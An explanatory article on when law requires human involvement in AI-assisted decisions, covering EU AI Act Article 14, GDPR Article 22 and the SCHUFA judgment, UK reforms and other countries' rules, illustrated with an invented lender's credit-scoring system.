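# Human review of AI decisions: when it is required for high-risk systems and after incorrect outcomes

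## What it means to require a human in an AI decision

Human review of AI decisions means having a person approve, supervise or re-examine decisions that an organisation makes with the help of an AI system. Banks, employers, insurers and public authorities use such systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job, a policy or a benefit, and some laws now require a person to be involved. In the European Union, the EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively (from December 2027 for many of them), and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. In the United States, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* lets people request human review of certain decisions that go against them. These laws differ in the stage at which they involve a person and in what triggers the requirement.

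### From data to effect

In this invented example, a lender uses an AI system to handle loan applications. The system's input data are the applicant's answers on a form and their credit history. From these it infers an output, which under the EU AI Act's *Article 3* may be a prediction, a recommendation, content or a decision. Here the output is a score that estimates how likely the applicant is to repay.

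A score becomes a decision only when it is compared with a threshold that someone at the lender has set. Applicants who score at or above the threshold get the loan, and the rest do not. The decision takes effect when the lender pays out the money or sends the refusal. Where to set the threshold is a business choice. A higher threshold excludes more people who would default, but also more who would repay.

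Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan. Of these, 8,000 would repay it and 2,000 would not. The system refuses 800 of those who would repay and 1,600 of those who would not.

The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, here the lender. A bank that builds its own scoring system is both. The operator is the person at the deployer who reads the output and acts on it or oversees it. This is the everyday sense of the word, whereas the AI Act uses "operator" as a collective term for providers, deployers, importers and others. The affected person is the applicant.

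A person can intervene at any point in this chain. An employee can check the form before the system scores it, read the score and make the decision, confirm a refusal before the letter goes out, or reopen the case when the applicant complains. Someone can also monitor all the system's decisions and stop it from making more. The European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI gave examples of several of these roles, which Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) recount in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*. In one, only a human may reject a claim for social security benefits. In another, a machine may reject a credit card application, as long as a human can review the rejection afterwards. In a third, a driverless car has a stop button for its passenger, and its designers have also programmed it to stop when visibility is too poor for its sensors.

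How much a person can decide depends on when they enter the process. By the time a score appears on a screen, the system has already selected data and drawn inferences from it in steps the operator may never see. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, makes this point in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The operator may make the final decision on an application but still be choosing among options the system has framed.

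### A gate or a switch

People use the terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" loosely. "In the loop" can refer to an annotator who labels training examples, or to a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the spatial metaphor with a causal test of whether the process can still produce a decision without the person. If it cannot, the person is in the loop. If the process produces a decision by default, but the person can prevent, change or override it, the person is on the loop.

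At the lender, an operator who must confirm each refusal before the letter goes out acts as a gate. If the letters go out at six o'clock unless the operator stops one, the operator acts as a switch. The two jobs may look identical on the screen and take the same amount of time, but if the operator is ill, the letters wait under the first arrangement and all go out unreviewed under the second.

Older classifications tend to miss the difference between requiring a person's approval and giving them a chance to object. A well-known scale of automation ranks systems by how much authority the machine has. At level 5, the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to object before it goes ahead. These levels are only one step apart on the scale, but Baum and Laux think the person's role changes in kind between them.

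Whether there is a human in the loop also depends on the decision, so the question can't be answered until someone names one. In their example of a partly autonomous car, the driver is a gate for lane changes, because the driver has to confirm each one. The driver is a switch for routing, because the car picks its own route around traffic but the driver can overrule it. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to intervene, though a person may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand. A lender whose staff confirm refusals but never look at acceptances has a gate only for refusals.

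The value of a person's power to intervene depends on when they can use it. Baum and Laux call the role synchronous if the person can still act before the output takes effect, even if a batch of decisions waits overnight. It is asynchronous if the person reads the logs afterwards and adjusts the system's future behaviour, and anticipatory if the person sets limits in advance and revises them from experience. Reviewing the logs after an applicant has been refused does not help that applicant, although it might help later ones.

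Reopening a single refusal after it has taken effect fits none of these modes neatly. It happens too late to be synchronous, and it concerns one person's case, whereas an asynchronous review concerns the system's future behaviour. It is simplest to treat it as a second decision process with its own gate, since there is no new decision until a reviewer makes one. Lazcoz and de Hert call the same arrangement a human "out of the loop", so the phrases are unclear without a definition.

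*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) offers a rival scheme, which classifies systems by how much the person's answer can change the result. It uses the oracle machine from computability theory, a machine that pauses at certain points to query an outside source, here a human. In trivial monitoring, the human can only let the process continue or stop it. In endpoint action, the machine makes one real query at the end and the human's answer becomes the output. In involved interaction, the work passes back and forth many times. A route planner, for example, could offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the trip with the driver from the start.

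The two schemes classify compulsory sign-off differently. Baum and Laux treat it as a gate, however routine, because nothing takes effect without it. Chiodo and colleagues would class a person who can only accept or reject a single proposal as a trivial monitor, a role they place with humans on the loop. These classifications are compatible because the first depends on whether the person is necessary and the second on how much they can do. An operator who can only hold back a refusal letter is necessary but nearly powerless. An operator who can turn the refusal into a loan has much more influence, even though both perform the same sign-off.

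### The operator who approves everything

Suppose the lender requires an operator to confirm every decision, and the operator clicks "approve" each time without opening the file. This operator is in the loop by the causal test, because the lender can't send a letter without the click. But the lender refuses the same people it would have refused without an operator, including the 800 who would have repaid.

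Baum and Laux therefore reserve the word "overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the process consciously and intervene where necessary, so as to reduce the AI system's risks substantially. They don't specify how much reduction counts as substantial, and they concede that nobody has a ground truth for "safe enough". The clicking operator doesn't meet the definition, however "substantial" is interpreted. On their account, oversight is always a switch role, and a well-prepared person on the loop can protect applicants better than someone in the loop who reviews decisions perfunctorily.

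The same employee can both work with an AI system and oversee it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates a task layer, where people work with the AI system, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work and step in. A radiologist who reads scans with an AI tool belongs to the task layer, and acts in the oversight layer when overriding a wrong finding and reporting the pattern to the developers. Baum and Laux consider this combination workable but awkward, because the person who has to keep the process moving is also part of what that person is supposed to monitor. They suggest having someone independent review the decisions in aggregate when a deployer cannot separate the roles.

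Approval without review has happened on a large scale. In Robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for validating debt notices and could reject them. But their targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many staff processed them without a proper check, according to the EDPS. In Polish job centres from 2014 to 2019, advisers were formally allowed to overrule an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support. They had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to overrule it, and some local managers discouraged or forbade doing so, which left some advisers unable to use that power in practice.

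A high rate of agreement is weaker evidence. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure would be consistent with a good tool or with automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Telling the two apart would require knowing what the officers did when VioGén was mistaken. According to the EDPS, if an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process is in effect automated.

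### Triggers before and after a decision

The law can require human involvement before an AI system makes any decision. The AI Act bases its oversight requirements on the type of use, so they apply to high-risk systems, including those that assess credit, whatever the outcome of a particular application. Where GDPR Article 22 forbids a significant decision "based solely on automated processing", the deployer must involve a person before the decision takes effect.

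Other triggers apply only after the decision. An applicant may ask for a review of an adverse outcome, which is the route in the Colorado law, or for an explanation of the decision, which someone at the lender has to be able to give. Somebody may also discover an error, whether through a complaint, the operator, or the provider's own monitoring of the system in use. The error may affect many cases besides the one that revealed it. If the system misreads the income field on every form, for example, a reviewer can't fix the problem file by file.

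Who benefits depends on when the duty applies. A duty that applies beforehand covers all applicants, including those who would never complain, but the deployer bears the cost for all of them. A duty that applies only on request costs far less and concentrates reviewers' time on cases where the applicant has something to add, but it helps only those who come forward. Lazcoz and de Hert cite the legal scholar Reuben Binns, who objects that a successful challenge takes resources that some people lack, and that a person who wrongly received a benefit has no reason to challenge the decision. Review on request will therefore find mistaken refusals but miss mistaken approvals.

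### Adverse and incorrect outcomes

An adverse outcome is a decision that goes against the affected person, while an incorrect outcome is one that rests on wrong data, a wrong inference or a misapplied rule. The Colorado General Assembly's statute treats the two separately. Its definition of an adverse outcome covers decisions that deny, end or materially reduce someone's access to a loan, a job or another listed service, or that offer materially worse terms. The definition does not mention error. People have a separate right to have factually incorrect personal data corrected, but this right does not cover predictions or scores. An applicant can have a wrong income figure corrected and the decision reconsidered, but has no right to have the score itself corrected.

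All the hypothetical lender's refusals are adverse. The 1,600 refusals of people who would not have repaid are also correct, at least as predictions. The other 800 are incorrect because those applicants would have repaid. An incorrect decision is not necessarily careless, since a score can be a fair reading of the data and still be wrong about the person. Some approved applicants will not repay their loans, so those approvals are incorrect but not adverse.

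An applicant who is refused a loan knows at once that the decision is adverse, but nobody knows whether it is incorrect, because the applicant has no loan to repay. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes it in lending, admissions and bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge has released the defendant.

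*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that testing credit algorithms on approved applicants systematically misstates how accurate and fair they are across everyone who applied. One possible correction uses a shadow variable, which is a fact recorded for all applicants that helps predict repayment but played no separate part in who was accepted. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and found no usable shadow variable there or in a second, much larger case. Bücker argues that this was to be expected, because a lender trying to predict repayment will use whatever predicts it, and a fact used to select applicants cannot serve as a shadow variable.

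We know that 800 of the invented lender's refusals were wrong, but real lenders have no such count. A reviewer who opens a real refused file cannot tell whether the applicant would have repaid. The reviewer can check whether the income is right, whether the debt on the credit record belongs to this applicant and whether the lender applied its own rule, because mistakes of that kind show up in the file. A wrong inference about a loan that the lender never made mostly does not. If applicants had to prove an error before anyone would look at their case, people refused on a wrong inference could hardly ever get a review. If they had to show an adverse outcome instead, they could do so on the day the refusal letter arrived.

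## When a high-risk use requires human oversight

The EU AI Act ties its oversight duty to the type of use, so the provider has to classify a system before selling it or putting it into service.

Under Article 6 of the Act, an AI system can be classed as high-risk either through EU product safety law or through a list of uses in Annex III. The most detailed guide to both routes is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. They still appeared to be a draft in early December 2026. According to Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

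### The product route

An AI system must meet two conditions under Article 6(1). It must be a product covered by one of the safety laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, lifts or toys, or a safety component of such a product. The safety law must also require a third party to assess the product's conformity.

A component can be a safety component either because it is meant to prevent or reduce danger or because its failure would cause danger. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Saving energy is not a safety purpose, but the system is a safety component if its failure could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or an explosion. A system that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because the worst its failure could cause is a cold house or a higher bill. In July 2026 the EU wrote much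 the same distinction into Article 6 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Purely financial loss does not count as danger, so the lender's scoring system cannot become high-risk by this route.

Not all high-risk products come under Article 14, the Act's rule on human oversight. The Act's requirements apply directly to products under the laws in Section A of Annex I. For products under the laws in Section B, which include cars and aircraft, each sector's own legislation is supposed to adopt equivalent requirements later. The European Parliament wanted to move all the Section A laws into Section B. The Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states' governments, rejected this in April because sectors such as medical devices, toys and lifts would have largely escaped the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future.

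The final regulation moved only machinery. An AI safety component in an industrial robot can therefore be high-risk while its oversight rules come from machinery law. The Commission must add matching requirements to that law by August 2028. For Section A products, the Commission can also limit particular AI Act requirements, including Article 14, where the product's own law already gives equivalent protection.

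### The listed uses and the lender's score

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if its intended purpose matches a specific use on the list. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, except those used to detect fraud.

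The lender's system estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan, so it falls under point 5(b). A separate fraud detector does not, even though applicants it blocks don't get a loan. A system used only for lending to companies is also outside point 5(b), even if it considers an owner who backs the loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. A fixed rule that staff wrote, such as refusing everyone below a certain income, is probably not an AI system.

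Sole traders are a harder case. The European Commission counts them as natural persons even when they act commercially, but in one example, where the owner's business is not a legal entity, it concludes that a credit score based only on business data does not evaluate a natural person. It isn't obvious which of such an owner's data belong to the business.

Classification depends on the purpose the provider gives the system in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. If the provider of a general-purpose AI system, such as a chatbot, presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material shows the product scoring borrowers. If the provider has properly excluded credit scoring and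 a lender uses the chatbot for it anyway, the lender has changed the intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties under Article 25.

### Four exceptions

A system on the Annex III list can still avoid the high-risk class under Article 6(3), because some tools used in lending or hiring have no material influence on the decision. The provider has to show that the system is intended for one of four kinds of task:

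- a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents or sorting incoming files into fixed categories
- improving the result of work a person has already completed, for instance by polishing a drafted text
- detecting patterns in past decisions, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless there is proper human review
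- preparing for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim.

The European Commission reads all four exemptions narrowly. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for is a procedural task, but labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" or scoring them is not, because the system is then making a judgement that affects the assessment. A tool that checks a person's finished work may flag contradictions but may not offer a substantially different solution. A task is no longer preparatory once the system produces a recommendation or evaluation of the particular case.

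The provider makes this assessment itself. It must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, but it does not have to prove separately that the system is harmless. Market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, can overrule the assessment and fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around the rules.

The lender's score fits none of the four exceptions because it evaluates a particular applicant and largely determines whether that person gets a loan. Even if it did fit one, it would still be high-risk, because a listed system that profiles people always is. Profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation, as a credit score does.

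### Adding a reviewer does not change the class

The lender's system is still high-risk even if an operator reads every score before making a decision. In the European Commission's view, human involvement "has no effect on the classification" because it does not change the system's purpose or the area in which it is used.

A provider cannot avoid high-risk status by requiring a person to approve each output. If it could, it would also avoid the duty to make that person's oversight effective, because that duty follows from high-risk status. The system would then be exempt from the high-risk rules even if the operator clicked "approve" without opening the file.

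Human work can still serve as evidence of what a system does. If a system only checks loan officers' finished assessments for contradictions, the order of the work helps to show that the system improves a completed human activity. The exception for pattern detection requires human review. The Commission expects that review to be meaningful and comprehensive, so the reviewer has to reconsider the material behind the original decision as well as the discrepancy the system flagged. In both cases, the provider qualifies for the exception by limiting the system's task, not by promising that someone will look at the output.

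### Linked and agentic systems

Several AI systems may contribute to one decision. A lender might use one AI agent to read bank statements, another to estimate how stable an applicant's income is and a third to combine the results into a recommendation. The draft guidelines treat such an arrangement as a single system if its combined outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The parts then lose any exception they might have qualified for separately, such as an exception for reading statements as a narrow procedural task. Otherwise, a provider could avoid the rules by splitting a high-risk system into parts that look harmless. The European Commission expressly applies this approach to agentic AI systems that interact through linked actions.

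A procedural component can keep its exception if it is separable and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the case. This test will be hard to apply because it sets no limit on how much a component may contribute before it stops being separable. Data Protection Report notes that the draft treats CV parsers, which turn a CV into structured data, as eligible for an exception. But if a parser's data go straight into a ranking of candidates, the parser seems to feed an output that materially influences the case, and a parsing error could keep someone from getting an interview.

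### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, and give them suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements and risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

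Under Article 14(3), oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system where this is technically feasible, such as a queue that holds back the lender's refusals when they are close to the threshold. It can also identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as having a trained loan officer examine a sample of refusals every day before the letters go out. The provider may use either kind of measure or both, but it must identify them before the system goes on the market, so it cannot sell a scoring system and leave the lender to devise the oversight.

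None of this requires a person to approve every decision. Article 14 would allow the lender's system to issue its 2,400 refusals automatically, provided that a competent person could follow what it was doing and intervene effectively, though the GDPR may separately forbid decisions made this way. Article 14(4) lists what the overseer must be able to do, including disregarding an output and stopping the system. In the terms used earlier, the Act requires a switch and lets the deployer add a gate, but an operator who approves everything unread would not satisfy the Act.

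Article 14's requirement that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system is hard to test, and the article sets no minimum number of errors that an overseer must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on whether oversight works. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that the lender's screen has a stop button, but not that anyone would press it at the right moment. The proportionality requirement suggests that authorities should demand stronger evidence for systems that can do more damage, but it doesn't specify how much stronger.

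### Two people for a biometric match

The EU AI Act does require people to confirm each result from one kind of system, remote biometric identification. These systems identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their face, gait or other biometric data with a reference database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

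This rule requires two people to confirm each result before anyone acts on it, and it applies in addition to the general oversight measures. Lawmakers explicitly required confirmation of every result where they wanted it, which supports the view that the general measures do not require individual sign-off.

A small change in what a system does can bring it under the two-person rule. In an example from the European Commission, an automated border gate compares a traveller's face with the photograph in their passport chip. The rule does not apply because this is biometric verification. If the gate also compares the face with a criminal database, it is carrying out remote biometric identification, and the rule can apply.

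Under the Act's recital on biometric checks, the two people the rule requires can come from the same organisation, and one of them can be the system's operator. It may be enough for the system to log their separate verifications automatically. A broad exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law can treat the requirement as disproportionate and waive the second person.

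In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exception can remove the extra check where a mistake would do the most harm. The argument for the exception is that waiting for a second officer can also cause harm, for example when police are searching for a missing child. Even where the exception applies, the rest of Article 14 remains in force.

### The postponed dates

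The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 to products under Annex I. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The provider of the lender's system therefore has no obligations under Article 14 until 2 December 2027.

The main argument for the delay is that technical standards are missing. A provider that follows a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to comply with the requirements that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing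 the rest. Without a standard on oversight, each provider would have to work out for itself what overseeing a system "effectively" requires, and might have to redo the work later. Member states were also late in setting up national authorities. Lawmakers concluded that the added costs of keeping the original date were not justified.

However, applicants have to wait sixteen months longer for the protection, and could wait much longer for some systems. Under the amended Article 111(2), a system already on the market when the rules begin to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling the same type and model on the same terms. A scoring system first sold in November 2027 could therefore be sold to new lenders for years without coming under Article 14. A lender that retrains its model every year would have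 to establish whether retraining counts as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design does not change.

The original Act already exempted older systems, but only those brought out before 2 August 2026. When lawmakers extended the deadline for compliance, they also moved this cut-off, which gave providers sixteen more months to bring out exempt systems. They could have given everyone more time to comply without moving the cut-off. Providers needed more time because standards were lacking, but that does not explain why a system sold during the extra time should be exempt afterwards.

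The new dates also don't depend on the standards being ready. If the standards bodies are late again, providers will face a similar problem in December 2027. The Commission's guidance may help with classification in the meantime, although William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* points out that it arrived in the same week that the deadlines moved. Some preparation can start without the standards. For example, a lender can already give its loan officers the time, training and authority to overturn a score.

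### Risk levels in the United States, South Korea and Canada

US federal agencies must also base human oversight on risk. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The agency must then ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability suited to the use. This test depends on how much weight the output carries in the decision, whereas the AI Act starts from the purpose the provider intended. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular use, with written reasons, if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The memorandum does not bind private lenders.

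South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies to private businesses and is closer to the EU's approach. It lists areas in which AI may be high-impact, including loan screening, and requires the businesses responsible for a high-impact system to have people manage and supervise it. Like Article 14, the Act requires supervision but does not require a person to approve each loan.

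Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers administrative decisions by federal institutions. Before using a system, the institution completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels according to how serious and reversible its effects may be. At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. If a federal loan programme's scoring system were placed at level III, an official would have to make the final decision on each loan, whereas Article 14 would allow the system to decide as long as someone could effectively step in.

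## When a machine may not decide alone

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the lender's system could send all 2,400 refusals by itself, provided that a competent person could step in. Article 22 of the GDPR is stricter and applies whether or not the AI Act classes the system as high-risk. It has applied since May 2018, so the postponement of the AI Act's dates does not affect it.

### The three conditions of Article 22

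Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that this right applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and its effect is legal or similarly significant.

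The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court reads the word broadly. A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or legal status, as when an authority denies a housing benefit or a company cancels a contract. Its effect is similarly significant if it changes the person's circumstances to a comparable degree without changing their rights. Recital 71, part of the explanatory text that accompanies the GDPR's articles, gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The lender's unreviewed refusals match the credit example almost exactly.

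The CJEU treats Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, even though the word "right" suggests that the applicant has to claim something. A company can breach it even if nobody objects, so the lender cannot automate its refusals and wait for complaints.

### Three exceptions

Article 22(2) allows a solely automated decision in three cases:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person
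- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards
- the person has given explicit consent.

A company that relies on a contract or on consent must also let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision. In all three cases, Article 22(4) bars decisions based on special categories of data, such as health or ethnic origin, unless the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Either exception also requires suitable safeguards.

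The contract exception seems to suit lending, but it applies only if the automated decision is "necessary". If a loan officer needed ten minutes for each of the 10,000 applications, review would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly one employee's working year. That is expensive but possible, so the lender might struggle to show that automation is necessary and not merely cheaper. A lender that promises an answer within seconds has a better argument, although it created the need for speed by making that promise.

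Consent has a different weakness. Under the GDPR, people must give it freely, and an applicant who can't get a loan any other way has little freedom to refuse. The lender could solve this by letting applicants choose to have a loan officer decide instead, as long as those who do are no worse off.

### When the score is already the decision

Until 2023 it was unclear whether a company could stay outside Article 22 by producing only a score and leaving the decision to someone else. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to make their payments and sells the results to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in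 broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

After the data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, she went to court. The German court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that this was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

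The CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The concept of a decision is broad enough to include a calculated probability of repayment, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. The score therefore played a determining role, and producing it was already a decision with a significant effect on OQ, the loan applicant.

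The Court was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its scoring, because it would not have made the decision. The bank would have to explain it but usually couldn't, because it didn't have the information.

After this judgment, a credit agency whose customers draw strongly on its scores needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2). The German court doubted that a national law on scoring could provide one, because that law regulated only the use of scores and not their calculation. The agency's position is also awkward because the legal status of its score depends partly on how its customers use it. The same score could be a decision if one bank refuses everyone below 600, but only information if another bank weighs it against many other factors.

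If the invented lender bought its scores from an agency and refused nearly everyone with a low one, the agency's scoring would fall under Article 22. In the example so far, the lender runs its own system. The judgment applies less clearly there, because the gap that worried the Court doesn't arise when one company both calculates the score and refuses the loan. But the Court's broad reading of "decision" doesn't depend on who calculated the score, and if the lender's staff merely pass on the system's result, the process is solely automated anyway.

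A lender is harder to classify if its officers read every file carefully and still agree with the score 95% of the time. The CJEU set no rate of agreement above which a lender counts as drawing strongly on a score. The rate does not settle the question, just as it did not for the police officers who used VioGén. The lender would therefore need records of what else its officers considered and of cases where this changed the outcome.

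### What makes human involvement meaningful

A company cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a person who has no influence on the decision. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require the person's involvement to be more than "a token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish authority (AEPD), repeats this test and adds that participation must be active, not symbolic. A decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without influencing the result, but not if the employee treats the output as a recommendation and takes other factors into account.

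These guidelines leave many questions open. The Dutch data protection authority acknowledged in its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) that nobody had yet fully defined what makes intervention meaningful.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) goes into more detail in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance published on 31 March and open to comments until 29 May. The guidance interprets UK law, which now differs from the EU's, but both rely on the same idea of meaningful involvement, which can be applied to the lender.

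The person has to act before the lender applies the decision to the applicant, while it can still change. A loan officer who reads the file after the refusal letter has gone out may help the applicant, but the refusal was still solely automated. The ICO gives the example of a bank where a system sets credit limits in real time and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. That later review does not count as involvement in the original decision.

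The person also has to weigh the case. The ICO expects reviewers to consider the data and factors behind the decision and to have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. In one ICO example, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The manager's involvement is meaningful even though the system started the process. The lender's officer cannot weigh a case when the screen shows only "refer: 412".

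Finally, the person must be able to change the result in practice. An officer who needs a director's signature to approve a low-scoring applicant, but not to refuse one, has much less discretion than the job description suggests.

According to the ICO, these criteria apply every time someone makes a decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Suppose a loan officer reads one in twenty of 2,400 refusals before the letters go out. The other 2,280 applicants receive a solely automated decision. A lender that samples this way could comply with the oversight requirement in Article 14 of the AI Act and still breach Article 22. Reading all 2,400 refusals at ten minutes each would take 400 hours.

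Designing the system does not count as involvement either, because the designer finishes before anyone applies. Typing in the data also does not count. But if staff set a simple rule in advance and a machine only applies it, the ICO may treat the staff as having made the decision. Its example is a shop that decides which payment cards to accept. A system that uses letting history and payment behaviour to judge whether someone would be a risky tenant is different, because it evaluates the person.

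Companies do not always know when they are letting a machine decide alone. The ICO collected evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for a report on recruitment. Many described their tools as supporting human decisions, but the evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. The employers took part voluntarily, so the finding may not hold for employers in general. The problem may be more common among those who did not take part, since employers with worse practices had less reason to volunteer.

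### The United Kingdom allows what the EU forbids

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new Articles 22A to 22D have been in force since 5 February 2026. The ICO, quoted by Inside Privacy, says they turn a prohibition with exceptions into "a right of challenge with safeguards".

Under Article 22A, a decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect, and solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. These conditions are close to the EU's, but a decision that meets them is no longer unlawful by default.

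Article 22B keeps two restrictions on significant, solely automated decisions. First, a company may base such a decision even partly on special category data if the person has explicitly consented. Without that consent, the decision must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and it must also meet a condition of substantial public interest. Second, a company can't use "recognised legitimate interest" as its legal basis for these decisions. This basis is a new list of pre-approved public-interest purposes for which a company does not have to weigh the effect on people's rights. Companies can still rely on ordinary legitimate interests, which do require that weighing.

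In the UK, the hypothetical lender could therefore refuse all 2,400 applicants automatically if it had a lawful basis, used no special category data and provided the safeguards in Article 22C, which include human intervention on request. It would not have to show that automation was necessary for the contract.

One advantage of the UK approach is that lenders have less to lose by admitting that a machine makes the decision. In the UK, meaningful human involvement determines only whether the safeguards apply, whereas in the EU it can determine whether the whole process is lawful, which gives a lender a reason to appoint a nominal reviewer and call the process human. The disadvantage is that UK applicants now have to ask for the human reviewer that the EU rule would have provided. Binns's objection that some people lack the resources to do so applies here too.

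### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The EU might still move in the same direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus on data protection and privacy rules, which is separate from the AI amendments that became law in July 2026. The proposed article would list when a company may make solely automated decisions, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. A company could also treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would remove most of the lender's difficulty with the contract exception.

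EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, criticised the proposal for moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. One could reply that the exceptions would stay and that companies need to know what "necessary" means. But the word limits automation only if a company must sometimes have a person make the decision when a person could make it.

The member states seem to have been unconvinced. An early compromise draft in the Council left out the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position in October, but talks cannot start until the Parliament has its own, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Members of the Parliament had many amendments to settle first; *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy organisation noyb, analysed more than 1,000 of them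 on data protection and privacy. The package was still a proposal in mid-November, when Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, described trade union researchers' fears about its effect on workers. Article 22 still applies in its original form.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

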